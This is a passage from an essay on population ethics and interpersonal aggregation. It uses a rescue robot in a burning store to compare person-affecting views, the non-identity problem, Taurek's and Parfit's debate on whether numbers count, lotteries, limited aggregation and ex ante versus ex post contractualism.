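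The other idea is that an act must be justifiable to each person it affects. To test an act, one compares the complaints that each person could make against it. A complaint is a person's objection to an option that leaves them worse off than another would have. T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that people should act on principles no one could reasonably reject, is a well-known example.

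Someone can hold either idea without the other. A government economist might ignore everyone not yet born and still add up the gains and losses of the living. A contractualist might refuse to add up gains and losses across people, yet think we owe justification to people who will live in 300 years. In the original fire, only the demand for justification could change the choice of room, because Ana can ask to have her complaint compared with Ben's alone. Comparing complaints about lost chances of rescue is a separate and difficult problem.

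A utilitarian who ranks outcomes by total welfare cannot violate the person-affecting restriction as long as the robot's choice does not affect who exists. If two outcomes contain exactly the same people and one has a lower total, at least one person must have less welfare in it. Arrhenius, in *The Person Affecting Restriction, Comparativism, and the Moral Status of Potential People*, argues more generally that versions of the restriction either have counterintuitive implications or are compatible with traditional theories such as utilitarianism.

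Some philosophers still think that adding up gains and losses across people abandons the person-affecting outlook. McKerlie holds that whoever judges one person's claim to outweigh another's takes an impersonal point of view, because the judgement is not made from either person's own. Bader disagrees in *Person-affecting utilitarianism*. People already weigh a pain today against relief next month, and a good result against the chance of a bad one, without supposing that any good belongs to nobody. Bader thinks we can weigh gains and losses across people in a similar way, from a plural point of view. An outcome can be better for Ana, Ben and Carla taken together although it is worse for Ana, just as three people can together be too heavy for a lift that could carry any one of them.

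Bader objects to utilitarians who value happiness because it makes the world better. He argues that they treat people as containers for happiness and would value adding a new happy person as much as an equal gain to someone who already exists. A person-affecting utilitarian values happiness because it is good for the person who has it. In the original fire case, both kinds of utilitarian would send the robot to the same room.

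### Counting Ana's children

Suppose that Ana, if she survives, will have two children with lives as good as hers, and that Ben and Carla will have none. (Whether a child she is already carrying would count is a separate question about moral status.) On the total view, the form of utilitarianism that also counts people who would exist only because of the choice, saving Ana leads to three good lives. Room A then scores 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 and Room B still scores 1.2, so the robot goes to Ana. On a person-affecting view that leaves the children out, Room A still scores 0.9 and Room B 1.2, so the robot goes to Ben and Carla.

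Even a 40% chance that Ana will have one child is enough to reverse the choice, since 0.9 × 1.4 is 1.26. A designer might compromise by giving a possible child only a fraction of an existing person's weight, but if Ana would have two children, any fraction above a sixth still sends the robot to her. A designer who accepted the total view would therefore want the robot to estimate how many children each casualty was likely to have. The robot would then favour the young, and perhaps people who look as though they want a family.

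The person-affecting answer depends on who counts as extra, and Thornley distinguishes several versions of the view. The table applies the simplest form of each, which gives no weight to extra good lives.

| Version | Whose welfare drops out | Where the robot goes |
|---|---|---|
| Presentism | People who do not exist yet | Room B |
| Necessitarianism | People whose existence depends on the choice | Room B |
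| Comparativism | People who exist in only one of the two outcomes | Room B |
| Harm minimisation | People in any outcome where they never exist | Room B |
| Actualism | People who never actually exist | Depends on what it does |

Actualism gives the designer no usable instruction. If the robot saves Ana and she has her children, they are actual people, so their welfare counts and saving her was best. If it saves Ben and Carla instead, the children never exist, so their welfare doesn't count and saving Ben and Carla was best. Thornley notes a similar pattern in one form of actualism, and adds that that form's requirements lack their usual force for someone who has yet to decide.

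The other views also have milder versions. On what Thornley calls soft views, the robot may go to Ana for the sake of her children if their lives would be good enough, but it never has to. On hard views it must not, because that would be worse for Ben and Carla.

In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit thought that choices affecting how many people exist raise the hardest questions in this area. Thornley gives an example involving far more people. A gift of $4,500 could save a child from malaria and add about 70 years of good life. The same money spent on preventing nuclear war might raise humanity's chance of surviving the century by only one in ten quadrillion. But if survival means a hundred quadrillion future lives of 70 years each, the expected gain is 700 years. Someone who finds the malaria gift obviously better probably thinks that people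 who may never exist don't have the same claim as a child who is ill now.

On the total view, that thought is a mistake, and rejecting it leads to what Parfit named the repugnant conclusion. Ten billion people with a welfare of 100 each have a total of one trillion. Two trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, at 1 each, have a total of two trillion, so on the total view the second world is better. Pummer objects in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem* that the total view can even require us to let everyone alive now bear enormous burdens in order to fill the far future with happy people. Arrhenius (2009) writes in *Can the Person Affecting Restriction Solve the Problems in Population Ethics?* that several theorists have hoped to escape such results by adopting the person-affecting restriction.

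There are positions in between. In *Causing People to Exist and Saving People's Lives*, McMahan (2012) argues that causing someone to have a good life gives them a noncomparative benefit, meaning that they would not have been worse off without it. There is then some moral reason to bring Ana's children into existence, and the problem is how to weigh it against saving someone's life. *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*, on the website utilitarianism.net, similarly accepts both kinds of reason but holds that a benefit sometimes matters more when going without it would be worse for somebody. This view seems closer to what most people believe than either extreme, but it doesn't specify a weight that a programmer could use, and in the fire any weight above a sixth is decisive.

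### The non-identity problem

Leaving possible people out of the sum looks less attractive when the choice is between different future people. Parfit's 1976 paper describes a woman who wants to become pregnant at once but has an illness that would give any child she conceives now a disability. The illness will have passed in two months, but if she waits, a different egg and sperm will meet and she will have a different child. Suppose she doesn't wait, and the child's life is well worth living. The child cannot truly say "if my mother had waited, I would have been born healthy", because that child would not have been born. The disability is also not an injury in any ordinary sense, and Parfit compares it to removing someone's leg to save their life.

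His better-known example, from 1984, is about a community that can either conserve its natural resources or use them up. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes the case, depletion makes life slightly better for the next two centuries and much worse afterwards. It also changes who is born. McMahan, in *Climate Change, War, and the Non-Identity Problem*, explains that when a large policy alters daily life, people meet different partners, and even couples who would have met anyway conceive their children at different times.

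Suppose that people living 300 years from now would have a welfare of 40 under depletion, while the different people who would live under conservation would have 80. The people at 40 could not have had 80, because they would never have existed under conservation. If a life at 40 is worth living, depletion is not worse for any of them, and it is better for people alive today. The person-affecting principle therefore implies that depletion is not the worse policy. Almost nobody believes this, and Parfit found the reasoning more disturbing than the conclusion. Someone might defend depletion by giving the distant future less weight, but the person-affecting principle gives no weight to a predictable collapse in the quality of life.

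Comparing complaints doesn't help, because no available option would have left a person with 40 better off. Courts have faced the same difficulty in suits for "wrongful life", brought on behalf of children with serious genetic disorders. The claim is that medical staff negligently failed to warn the parents or to use the available tests. With proper care, the parents would have had a different child instead, so most courts have held that the negligence did not leave this child worse off and have rejected the claim.

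### Miserable lives and happy lives

Most people think it is wrong to create a child who would be miserable, but permissible not to create one who would be happy. Philosophers call this pair of judgements the asymmetry. Narveson already defends it in his paper. He argues that a duty to prevent suffering can be broken only if somebody suffers, and a couple who knowingly have a miserable child break it because the child suffers. A couple who decline to have a happy child break no duty to make people happy, because there is nobody they have failed to make happy.

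Person-affecting ethics runs into trouble when it compares existing with never existing. If existing cannot be better for a person than never existing, it seems that it cannot be worse either. Thornley points out that, if an outcome is worse only when it is worse for someone, creating a person with an awful life is then no worse than creating nobody. The philosopher David Heyd accepts that such a choice is not wrong, though he does not call it permissible either. M. A. Roberts instead holds that a person's loss matters morally only in a future where that person exists. A miserable child's loss therefore matters if the child is created, but a happy child's loss from never being created does not. Most people want these judgements, but a sceptic may feel that Roberts's view only restates them.

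Under the asymmetry, Ana's future children would give the robot no reason to save her if their lives would be good, but a reason against saving her if their lives would be bad. On the views that Thornley calls very hard, creating a happy life, however happy, can never justify also creating a miserable one. Taken literally, these views would count against rescuing almost anyone young enough to have children, because at least one descendant will probably have a terrible life. On softer versions, good lives can make up for bad ones.

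### Repairs and what they cost

A few philosophers accept the argument about depletion and keep the restriction. David Boonin thinks that we resist the argument only because low welfare nearly always means that someone is worse off than they could have been, and we carry that reaction over to the rare cases where it does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that people who have studied Parfit's case keep the distinction in mind and still consider depletion wrong.

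Wide views let one possible person stand in for another. In Thornley's example, we can create either Healthy, with a welfare of 100, or Unhealthy, with a welfare of 1. On a narrow view they are two separate extra people, and either choice is permissible. On a wide view they are counterparts, treated as one person who could have 100 or 1, so we must create Healthy. Most people want this answer, but creating Healthy is not better for anybody, so the wide view has abandoned the requirement that a worse outcome be worse for someone. Parfit considered a similar move in 1976 and said that it seemed "a cheat".

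Wide views also face a problem when two policies would lead to populations of different sizes. Peter Singer suggested comparing the smaller population with an equal number of people from the larger one, choosing those who are best off. Parfit showed that this leads to circular rankings. The figures below are invented, but they follow the pattern of his example.

| Future | Number of people | Welfare of better-off half | Welfare of worse-off half | Average |
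|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| B | 200 | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| C | 400 | 7.5 | 3.5 | 5.5 |

The best-off 100 people in B have 9 each, while the average in A is 8, so B is better than A. The best-off 200 in C have 7.5 each, while the average in B is 7, so C is better than B. But the best-off 100 in C also have 7.5 each, which is less than the 8 in A, so A is better than C. These rankings form a cycle, so a planner who followed the principle could never settle on a policy.

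Harm-based views leave the claims about identity unchanged and redefine harm. Seana Shiffrin gives the example of a person who is injured by a gold bar dropped from the sky as a gift. The gold more than makes up for the injury, but the person has still been harmed. Elizabeth Harman holds that causing someone pain, disease or disability is enough to harm them, whether or not it leaves them worse off overall. On this view, depletion harms future people even though they owe their existence to it. But an operation to save a patient's life then counts as harm in the same way as a pointless wound, so defenders of the view need a further explanation of why the surgeon may operate. They also have to explain why anyone may have children, since every life contains some pain. Others say that harm begins below some normal quality of life, but they then have to specify that level.

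Those who think actions must be justifiable to each person can try a similar argument based on rights. Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who sign a contract to conceive a child and sell it into slavery. The child would not exist without the contract and has a life worth living, yet it seems to have a complaint, because everyone has a right not to be a slave. But if that right explains why the couple acted wrongly, it also seems to condemn a couple who are themselves slaves and have children who will inevitably be slaves. Rahul Kumar attributes the complaint to standpoints rather than to particular people, such as the standpoint of anyone whose life is at risk of serious hardship. This suits a robot's designers, who have to justify a rule to whoever turns out to be in Room A. It is less clear what the standpoint adds when the hardship can be avoided only if the person who would suffer it never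 exists.

Roberts thinks that the argument about depletion contains a mistake about probability. Harry, for example, will exist under depletion with a welfare of 40. Before the choice, his chance of being born under conservation was tiny, perhaps one in a trillion, but it was just as tiny under depletion, since nobody could have predicted which egg and sperm would meet. If Harry would have had a welfare of 80 under conservation, his expected welfare was twice as high under that policy, so depletion was worse for him. Roberts's reply saves the restriction in the depletion case, but it does not work where a person could not exist without the condition, as with some genetic disorders. Roberts suggests that in those cases it is less clear that anyone has done wrong.

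Bader's person-affecting utilitarianism is a more ambitious defence. Bader holds that an impartial evaluation should not depend on which people, actual or possible, occupy each position. He can therefore say, without appealing to what is good for the world, that Healthy is better than Unhealthy and that conservation would be better than depletion if both led to equally large populations. But comparing populations of different sizes by what is good for people would require saying that existing is better or worse for someone than not existing. Bader rejects this, so he holds that such populations are not comparable. His view avoids the repugnant conclusion because it does not rank the two worlds.

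The same problem arises in the burning store. If Ana would have two children and Ben and Carla none, a successful rescue from Room A leads to the birth of two people who would not exist after a rescue from Room B, so the outcomes are no longer comparable. Under this view, the designer can get an answer only by pretending that nobody will have children. Accepting that existence benefits a person would make the outcomes comparable, but then Ana's children gain by her rescue, and the sum is 2.7 again. Parfit warned in 1976 that a person-affecting principle may lead back to the total view unless one assumes that conceiving a person cannot affect them for the better.

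Thornley's own objection, which applies to both narrow and wide views, uses imaginary cases of fission, in which one person divides into two. Thornley concludes that person-affecting views either face the same kinds of problem as the total view or turn out not to be very person-affecting. He also has some sympathy for a shorter argument. Whether someone is "the same person" as someone else may be a matter of stipulation, and it would be strange if our obligations depended on that. Fission is of little practical concern to a robot's designer, but the argument suggests that identity is a weak basis for a rule about whom to save.

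### When identity matters for a machine

The person-affecting view hardly matters in a single rescue, because the robot's choice can't change who Ana, Ben and Carla are. The choice will have some effect on later births. *Infinite utility* (2021) assumes that any two futures eventually have no individuals in common, and the future presumably differs depending on whether Ana or Ben dies in the fire. But nobody can predict who those people will be, so later births give the robot no reason to prefer either room, except through the number of children each person is likely to have.

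A policy about machines can change who is harmed as well as how many. The closest discussion of this is Patrick Lin's *The Ethics of Saving Lives With Autonomous Cars Are Far Murkier Than You Think* (2013). Suppose that driverless cars halve the 32,000 deaths a year on American roads. They might do so by saving 20,000 people who would have died and killing 4,000 who would have lived if people had gone on driving. Lin compares this with Parfit's depletion case, in which a policy also changes who is affected. In a more extreme version, the cars save all 32,000 and kill 31,000 others. The net gain is 1,000 lives, but Lin doubts that we would be so quick to accept it.

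The comparison with depletion is loose, as Lin recognises. The new victims already exist, so each can make the ordinary complaint that the policy is worse for them. Lin defends the cars by arguing that the present victims are victims by bad luck, and that there is no apparent reason why they should die instead of somebody else. This seems right before anyone knows who will crash, though it would be little comfort to a family who could show that a human driver would have braked.

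Parfit illustrated how technology can change who is born by asking how many of us could truly claim that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and motor cars. If driverless vehicles alter where people live and whom they meet, many of the people born a few decades after their introduction would probably not have existed without them. On Parfit's No-Difference View, we should in practice reason as if our acts did not change who will exist. A regulator would therefore treat "whoever is crossing the road in 2070" as one person whom a safety rule can leave better or worse off.

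*In Defense of the Time-Relative Interest Account* distinguishes future individuals whose existence depends on a given act from those who will exist either way. A forum post, *Common-sense cases where "hypothetical future people" matter*, shows why this is important with the example of an engineer whose sea walls take 20 years to build and save thousands of people from a typhoon in 2042. It would be absurd to count only those who were over 20. A designer who programs rescue robots for decades of service is in a similar position, so presentism, which leaves out everyone not yet born, seems like the wrong view for that designer to take.

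Machines also differ from a depleted coalfield in that people can reprogram them. Suppose a manufacturer installs a bad rule in its robots today and keeps it for 60 years. A woman born in 2060 and injured by one of the robots in 2080 might not have existed without them, so perhaps she cannot complain about the original decision. But the manufacturer could have corrected the rule at any time after her birth without affecting whether she existed. She can complain about its failure to do so, which left her worse off.

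## Whether the numbers count: trading one person's loss against another's

The robot cannot change who Ana, Ben and Carla are, so the disagreement about the original fire is over whether to add up different people's losses. If we leave out the dog and any future children, the question is whether the deaths of Ben and Carla together weigh more than Ana's. Most people say they would save the larger group, but philosophers have found it surprisingly hard to prove that this is right to anyone who denies it.

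### Taurek's case against counting

The best-known denial that the numbers count came from Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?* In his main example, a man called David needs all of a drug supply to survive, while five other people each need a fifth of it. Taurek saw no duty to save the five. He said he would flip a coin, even with fifty people on the other side.

Taurek argued that if David had to choose, he could surely save himself rather than five strangers. Taurek thought that whatever is permissible for David must be permissible for a bystander, so the bystander may save David too. He also denied that five deaths are a worse outcome than one. The deaths of the five are worse for the five, and David's death is worse for David, but Taurek doubted that either outcome could be worse without being worse for someone in particular. He also refused to add suffering across people, because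 fifty people's mild headaches do not amount to a migraine that anyone experiences.

Muñoz (2024) points out in *Each Counts for One* that Taurek still thought a rescuer who can easily save someone must do so, and may not let anyone die needlessly. A robot that has reached Room B and can carry out both Ben and Carla may not leave Carla behind, because nobody else would lose anything if it rescued her. Taurek denies only that the robot has to choose Room B over Room A. Philosophers disagree about whether he thought the rescuer must toss a coin. Muñoz reads him as allowing the rescuer to save either group without tossing one.

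Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, replied that David's permission applies only to him, because it depends on what he himself would lose. Most people think someone may keep an arm rather than give it up to save a stranger's life. If that permission extended to everyone, a bystander would be allowed to save one stranger's arm and let another stranger die, even when the bystander would lose nothing by saving the life. The reply seems especially strong for a robot, which has no arm or friend to lose. Ana might be allowed to call her own robot to Room A, but that has no bearing on where the fire brigade should send its robot.

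Parfit also thought that Taurek already understood sums of suffering. A person might judge that having fifty headaches would be worse than having one migraine, without believing that headaches turn into migraines. "More suffering" has a clear sense there, and it has the same sense when fifty people have one headache each. Taurek could still deny that the larger sum matters morally. Parfit replied, "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more," meaning that we save the larger number because we give equal weight to saving each person.

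### Whether an extra person must make a difference

Taurek also appealed to equality, since he thought that a policy of saving the many fails to show equal concern for each person. Muñoz tests both claims by comparing the two views with voting rules. Majority rule treats voters as equals because swapping the names of two voters never changes the result. The same is true of unanimity rule, on which one option beats another only if everyone prefers it. Parfit's view resembles majority rule and Taurek's resembles unanimity rule. Ana alone can block a duty to go to Room B, but so could Ben or Carla if either were the one in Room A. Equality in this sense doesn't favour either view.

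Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon thought that equality requires more. Suppose that only Ana and Ben are in the fire, in separate rooms, and that the robot has the same chance of success in each. The robot may go to either. If Carla is in the room with Ben and the robot may still go to either room, she can complain that the rescuers are deciding exactly as they would have without her, as if her life had no significance. Kamm and Scanlon concluded that her presence must break the tie in favor of the room she shares with Ben.

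Kamm (2005), in *Aggregation and two moral methods*, revisited this argument and Michael Otsuka's criticism of it. Henning (2023), in *Numbers without aggregation*, finds the criticism convincing. If we compare people one at a time, Ana's claim ties with Ben's and also with Carla's. Carla breaks the tie only if we add her claim to Ben's, which the argument was supposed to avoid.

Carla's presence could also make a difference without deciding the matter. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, notes that a weighted lottery would satisfy her complaint, for example by raising Room B's chance of winning from a half to two thirds. Zhang adds that the case for saving the larger group seems to get stronger as the group grows from two people to a billion, and a tiebreaker cannot explain this.

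Muñoz objects that the premise assumes one more vote always breaks a tie, which isn't true of many fair rules. A club that requires a two-thirds majority treats its members equally, even though one extra vote often doesn't change the result. Under a unanimity rule, each voter can instead turn a defeat into a tie, and Kamm and Scanlon would have to explain why breaking ties matters more than creating them.

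Kamm gives a second argument in three steps. Saving Ben and Carla is better than saving Ben alone, because it is better for Carla and no worse for anyone else. Saving Ben alone is exactly as good as saving Ana alone, because only the names differ. Anything better than one of two equally good options is also better than the other, so saving Ben and Carla is better than saving Ana.

According to Muñoz, Taurek can reject the second step. Ana's death is a loss to Ana and Ben's is a loss to Ben, so even if neither is worse, it does not follow that one can replace the other. Philosophers say that such options are "on a par". Someone torn between a holiday in the mountains and one by the sea may still be torn after a small discount on the second. If the two had been exactly equal, the discount would have decided the choice. But parity has limits. The loss of one person's finger is on a par with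 the loss of another's, but saving a third person's life matters more than saving either finger. Taurek has to hold that saving an extra life, or even forty-nine, never makes a comparable difference.

Ignoring the numbers could also cause trouble in a machine that keeps revising its plans. *Don't Count on Taurek* argues that it leads to inconsistent choices. A robot might set out to save Ben and Carla, switch to saving Ana, and then switch to a plan that saves only Ben. Taurek's view permits each switch if the robot compares only the old plan with the new one. But Carla then dies for nothing, which the same view forbids. The robot could avoid this by keeping a record of the plans it had rejected.

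Nien-hê Hsieh, Alan Strudler and David Wasserman used a different argument. They imagined a commander who has armour for either one soldier or five, and argued that equipping the five comes closest to the ideal of equipping all six. Whether it does depends on how we measure distance from the ideal. Suppose we write 1 for each person saved and 0 for each person lost. Saving everyone in the store is then (1, 1, 1), a successful rescue from Room A is (1, 0, 0) and one from Room B is (0, 1, 1). By straight-line distance, Room B is 1 away from the ideal and Room A about 1.41. But Muñoz points out that Taurek could measure distance by the largest shortfall of any one person, which is 1 in both cases. Muñoz finds Taurek's view close to incredible, but conjectures that no argument from premises both sides accept will settle the dispute.

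### Reaching the larger number without a sum

Henning argues that people whose lives are at stake have a claim to a say in the decision as well as a claim to rescue, much as patients have a say over operations that would do them good. The robot can't satisfy both Ana's claim to rescue and Ben's, but it can satisfy everyone's claim to a say by giving each person one vote. Ana votes for Room A and Ben and Carla vote for Room B, so the robot goes to Room B without anyone adding one death to another.

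On this view, if the three voted to rescue Ana, the robot would have no reason left to prefer Room B. Henning mentions that many countries let patients who need several organs join waiting lists, even though the same organs could save several other people. He sees nothing wrong with this if the people affected helped set the rule democratically.

The robot can't hold a vote in a burning building, so it would have to assume how people would vote. A simple vote also ignores the odds. If the chance of success in Room B fell to 5%, Ben and Carla would presumably still outvote Ana, and the robot would save 0.1 people on average instead of 0.9. Henning thinks that numbers matter only when the harms are close enough in seriousness, and he seems to need a similar limit for chances. His argument also covers only rescue, so it doesn't give Ben and Carla a right to outvote Ana on whether to shut the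 fire door on her.

Zhang separates the reasons for adopting a rule from what the rule tells people to do. Someone who thinks that an act must be justifiable to each person separately cannot defend a rule by adding up its benefits. But each person may have their own reason to want a rule that takes the number of people into account. For Zhang, this reason is the demand for equal consideration. Everybody can make that demand individually, and Zhang interprets it as requiring that the larger group be saved. Muñoz notes that the argument assumes that two deaths are worse than one, which Taurek would deny. It may still help contractualists, who can accept that two deaths are worse while denying that a sum can justify an act.

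### Lotteries in the burning store

With the original odds, the robot could go straight to either room or choose one at random. The table gives each person's chance of survival and the average number of survivors.

| How the robot chooses | Ana | Ben and Carla, each | Average survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Room A | 90% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Coin toss | 45% | 30% | 1.05 |
| Lottery: Room A 40% of the time | 36% | 36% | 1.08 |
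| Lottery: Room A a third of the time | 30% | 40% | 1.10 |
| Always Room B | 0% | 60% | 1.20 |

Bradley (2009), in *Saving People and Flipping Coins*, traces Taurek's coin flip to the principle of giving people the greatest equal chances of survival available. The chances must be the greatest available because doing nothing would also give everyone an equal chance, of zero. A coin flip follows this principle only when both rescues are equally likely to succeed. In the burning store it favours Ana, because her room is easier to reach. To equalise the chances, the robot must go to Room A with probability p, where 0.9p = 0.6(1 − p), so p is 40%.

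The lottery that picks Room A a third of the time is equivalent to drawing one of the three names and going to that person's room. Each name is equally likely to be drawn, but the three people's chances of survival differ because the rooms hold different numbers of people. A designer who wants a fair lottery therefore has to decide which of these chances to equalise. A robot can draw a random number almost instantly, though Ana's family might reasonably want proof that it did.

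Giving equal chances loses 0.12 more lives per fire than always going to Room B, or about 120 more in a thousand fires. Parfit agreed that there is some reason to toss a coin, and that doing so loses no extra lives when the choice is between one stranger and another. When a toss might mean losing five people instead of one, he thought the loss outweighed the fairness. He added that it is bad luck to be the one whose claim is outweighed, and that a coin can only move this bad luck to someone else.

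Lawlor argues in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* that counting people and giving them equal chances can both matter. A coin toss may therefore be right between groups of 1,000,000 and 1,000,001 even if it would be wrong between one and five. This seems sensible, but it requires the designer to decide how many lives may be put at risk for the sake of fairness, such as whether 120 is too many in the burning store.

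### Which losses may add up

Anyone who lets some losses add up across people has to say whether all losses add up. If they do, enough headaches can outweigh a life, a conclusion the philosopher Alastair Norcross has defended. In Scanlon's best-known example against it, equipment has fallen on a technician in the transmitter room of a television station, crushing his hand and giving him extremely painful electric shocks. Freeing him means interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. His injury will not get worse if the rescuers wait an hour for the match to end, but he will be in agony until then. Scanlon thought they should free him at once, however many people are watching.

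Most people agree about Jones, but they also think that a rescuer should prevent a very large number of people from becoming paralysed rather than save one life. Scanlon suggested that a lesser harm counts against a greater one only if it is serious enough to be "relevant" to it, a view called limited aggregation. *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis 2024) describes the most popular version, by Alex Voorhoeve. The more serious the harm a person faces, the stronger their claim. Claims compete when the rescuer cannot satisfy them all, and the rescuer disregards any claim that is too weak compared with the strongest claim competing with it. The rescuer then adds up the remaining claims and chooses the option with the largest total.

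An engineer needs numbers to program this. Suppose that a death counts as 100, the loss of a leg as 20 and the loss of a finger as 3, and that a claim is relevant if it is at least a tenth as strong as its strongest competitor. A robot can save Ana's life, save six people from losing a leg each (120 in total), or save fifty people from losing a finger each (150 in total).

If the robot compares these options two at a time, it ranks saving the legs above saving Ana, because 120 exceeds 100. It ranks saving the fingers above saving the legs, because losing a finger is relevant to losing a leg and 150 exceeds 120. But it ranks saving Ana above saving the fingers, because losing a finger is not relevant to losing a life. Francis accepts that limited aggregation produces such cycles.

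Voorhoeve's rule does give an answer when all three options are open. Ana's claim excludes the fingers, and the robot goes to save the legs. But if Ana then walks out by herself, her claim no longer excludes the fingers, so the robot turns round and saves those instead. Six people lose their legs because Ana, whom the robot had already decided not to rescue, is safe. A defender could accept this by arguing that what someone can reasonably ask for depends on who else is in danger, but the result would still be hard to explain to the six.

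The test of relevance needs a defence. Zhang objects that Scanlon never explains what makes one harm relevant to another, or why someone who rejects adding up harms may still add up the relevant ones. Zhang starts from the idea that a headache is too trivial to count against another person's survival, so a claim to avoid a headache loses its force in that situation.

Parfit doubted that we put the person facing the greatest harm first because of how serious the harm is. We may do so because that person would otherwise be the worst off. To separate the two explanations, he imagined a choice between saving one person with arthritis from going blind and saving any number of blind people from getting arthritis. Blindness may be a much greater harm than arthritis, but anyone who isn't helped ends up with both conditions, so the single person would be no worse off than the blind people. Anyone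 who hesitates over this choice is not simply giving priority to the greater harm. Parfit also observed that a thousand small pains could be worse for one person than a day of agony, so it would be odd if no number of small pains could be worse when spread across different people.

Scanlon's example may be untypical too. Munoz-Dardé, in *The Distribution of Numbers*, considers closing every school and university to pay for research that would save a person with a rare disease. As in the television case, one grave loss is set against a small loss to each of very many people, yet most of us hesitate to close the schools. The difference may be that missing an education is more serious than missing part of a football match. If so, we have to judge what each small loss means in a person's life, and a score for its size may not capture that.

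Rüger (2020), in *Essays in the Ethics of Distribution*, proposes a more modest version. If one person has a much stronger claim than anyone whose interests conflict with theirs, the rescuer should satisfy that claim. Otherwise the rescuer should bring about the best outcome, which may mean adding everything up. The designer would still have to put a number on "much stronger". In the original fire the number hardly matters, because everyone faces death and the chances of rescue are similar. Under limited aggregation, the robot goes to Room B, which has a total of 1.2 against 0.9.

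### Agreeing on a rule before the fire

Workers who are equally likely to end up in any of the three places do better under the Room B rule, by 40% to 30%, so each has reason to prefer it without adding one person's loss to another's. Taurek did not object to such a policy. *Save the Five* quotes his discussion of people who jointly own a rescue resource and agree in advance to save the largest number, because this maximises each owner's chances. The rescuer's duty then comes from the agreement, so Taurek could support the Room B rule for a workforce that had adopted it and still deny that a robot must go to Room B without such an agreement.

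*Save the Five* argues that he should have conceded more. Six people are numbered 1 to 6, and a die has already decided which one goes to a small island while the other five go to a bigger one. The rescuers do not know the result. For each person, they can press one button that saves that person only if their number came up, or another that saves them only if it did not. The second button gives the person a five-in-six chance instead of one in six and affects no one else, so it seems obvious that the rescuers should press it. Pressing it for all six is the same as sending the ship to the bigger island, so anyone who would press it for each person seems committed to saving the five.

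Taurek's followers can reply that the case is different once the rescuers know who is where. *Save the Five* asks what they would have to learn. Learning that the person on the small island comes second in alphabetical order does not seem to cancel a duty to the other five, nor does learning a name or seeing a photograph. A rescuer who knew the six people's lives in detail might be in a different position. But Taurek's view would then apply only when the rescuer knows the people well and yet has no special reason to favour any of them, so it would no longer cover rescues of strangers.

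The argument applies well to a robot in smoke, which may detect one person in Room A and two in Room B without being able to identify them. On its evidence, going to Room B gives each of the three workers a 40% chance of rescue, even though the fire has started and Ana knows she is alone. If the robot then identifies Ana in Room A by her badge, her chance under that plan drops to zero. But the number of people it can expect to save has not changed, so it would be strange if the badge alone gave it a reason to turn round.

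The agreement breaks down when people know where they are likely to be. Suppose a worker is alone in Room A in a fraction q of fires and is otherwise one of the two in Room B. Their chance of survival is 0.9q under the Room A rule and 0.6(1 − q) under the Room B rule, so they should prefer the Room B rule only if q is below 40%. The average worker is alone a third of the time, which is not far below 40%. Someone who is alone in Room A on half of all shifts has reason to object, and if Ana always works alone, she has no chance of survival under the Room B rule.

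Taurek thought it unfair to make someone pay for a rescue service that would always put others first, and he suggested that the service flip a coin. Parfit answered that the others should pay that person's share. By the same reasoning, Ana should not have to help pay for the robot, but being excused from paying does not help her once the store is on fire. Her employer could do more for her by rotating the shifts.

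### Complaints before and after the event

Contractualists compare complaints one person at a time, but when the results are uncertain they have to decide which complaints to compare. Ex ante contractualists give a possible loss less weight the less likely it is. If the robot goes to Room B, Ana loses a 90% chance of survival. If it goes to Room A, Ben and Carla lose a 60% chance each. Ex ante contractualists would send the robot to Ana, because her complaint is larger than either Ben's or Carla's, whereas adding the chances would favor Room B.

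The answer changes again if the contractualist also allows lotteries. Sending the robot to Room A 60% of the time gives Ana a 54% chance of rescue and the others 24% each, so everyone falls 36 points short of their best possible chance. Any other lottery would leave someone with a larger shortfall. Equalising complaints in this way favours Ana, who is easier to rescue, whereas equalising everyone's chance of rescue would send the robot to her only 40% of the time.

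Ex post contractualists judge choices by how things turn out. In the fire, this gives little guidance at first, because under either choice someone may die whom the other could have saved, and those deaths would be equally bad. Rüger recommends choosing the option with the smaller expected strongest complaint. If people have a complaint only when the other choice would have saved them, the expected strongest complaint is 0.6 against Room A and 0.9 against Room B, so under this rule the robot should also go to Ana.

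Ex ante and ex post contractualism support different choices in an example from Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The other gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) values full health at 10, life with a paralysed leg at 8 and death at 0. The risky vaccine then has an expected value of 9.99 for each child, compared with 8 for the safe one, so ex ante contractualism supports the risky vaccine. But about a thousand children would die if it were used, and each would have a stronger complaint than any child left with a paralysed leg by the safe vaccine, so ex post contractualism supports the safe one. Frick defends the risky vaccine by arguing that a doctor who had only one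 child to treat, and cared only about that child, would use it.

Rüger finds this argument seductive but rejects it, and one of his cases shows why. A villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. He will either fire at the one box made of ordinary glass, killing the person inside, or at the 25 boxes made of heavy glass, which will stop the bullets but crack, disfiguring the hostages and leaving them at 9.5. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the weak box, a contractualist protects her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a one-in-26 chance of being in the weak box. Each hostage's expected loss is then 0.38 under the first option and 0.48 under the second, so ex ante contractualism lets the villain kill whoever is in the weak box. Rüger cannot see why it should matter whether the boxes are opaque.

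A robot that minimised the largest ex ante complaint would have the same defect. While it didn't know who was in which room, it would go to Room B, which is better for everyone given what it knows. Once it had read the badges, it would go to Room A. Fitting it with a badge reader would reduce the average number of survivors from 1.2 to 0.9.

Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, describes two other difficulties for the ex ante view. In the first, a hundred labourers are about to work in a field that contains an unexploded mine, and the only person who can remove it will catch pneumonia by doing so. The explosion would be ten times as bad for its victim as the pneumonia would be for the rescuer. But each labourer faces only a 1% risk, so each has a complaint only a tenth as strong as the rescuer's, and the ex ante view permits the rescuer to leave the mine in place. In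 the second, a rule allows doctors to perform painful experiments on a few people chosen at random. If the medical benefits are large enough, the rule may be in everyone's interest beforehand, but most people would still condemn it.

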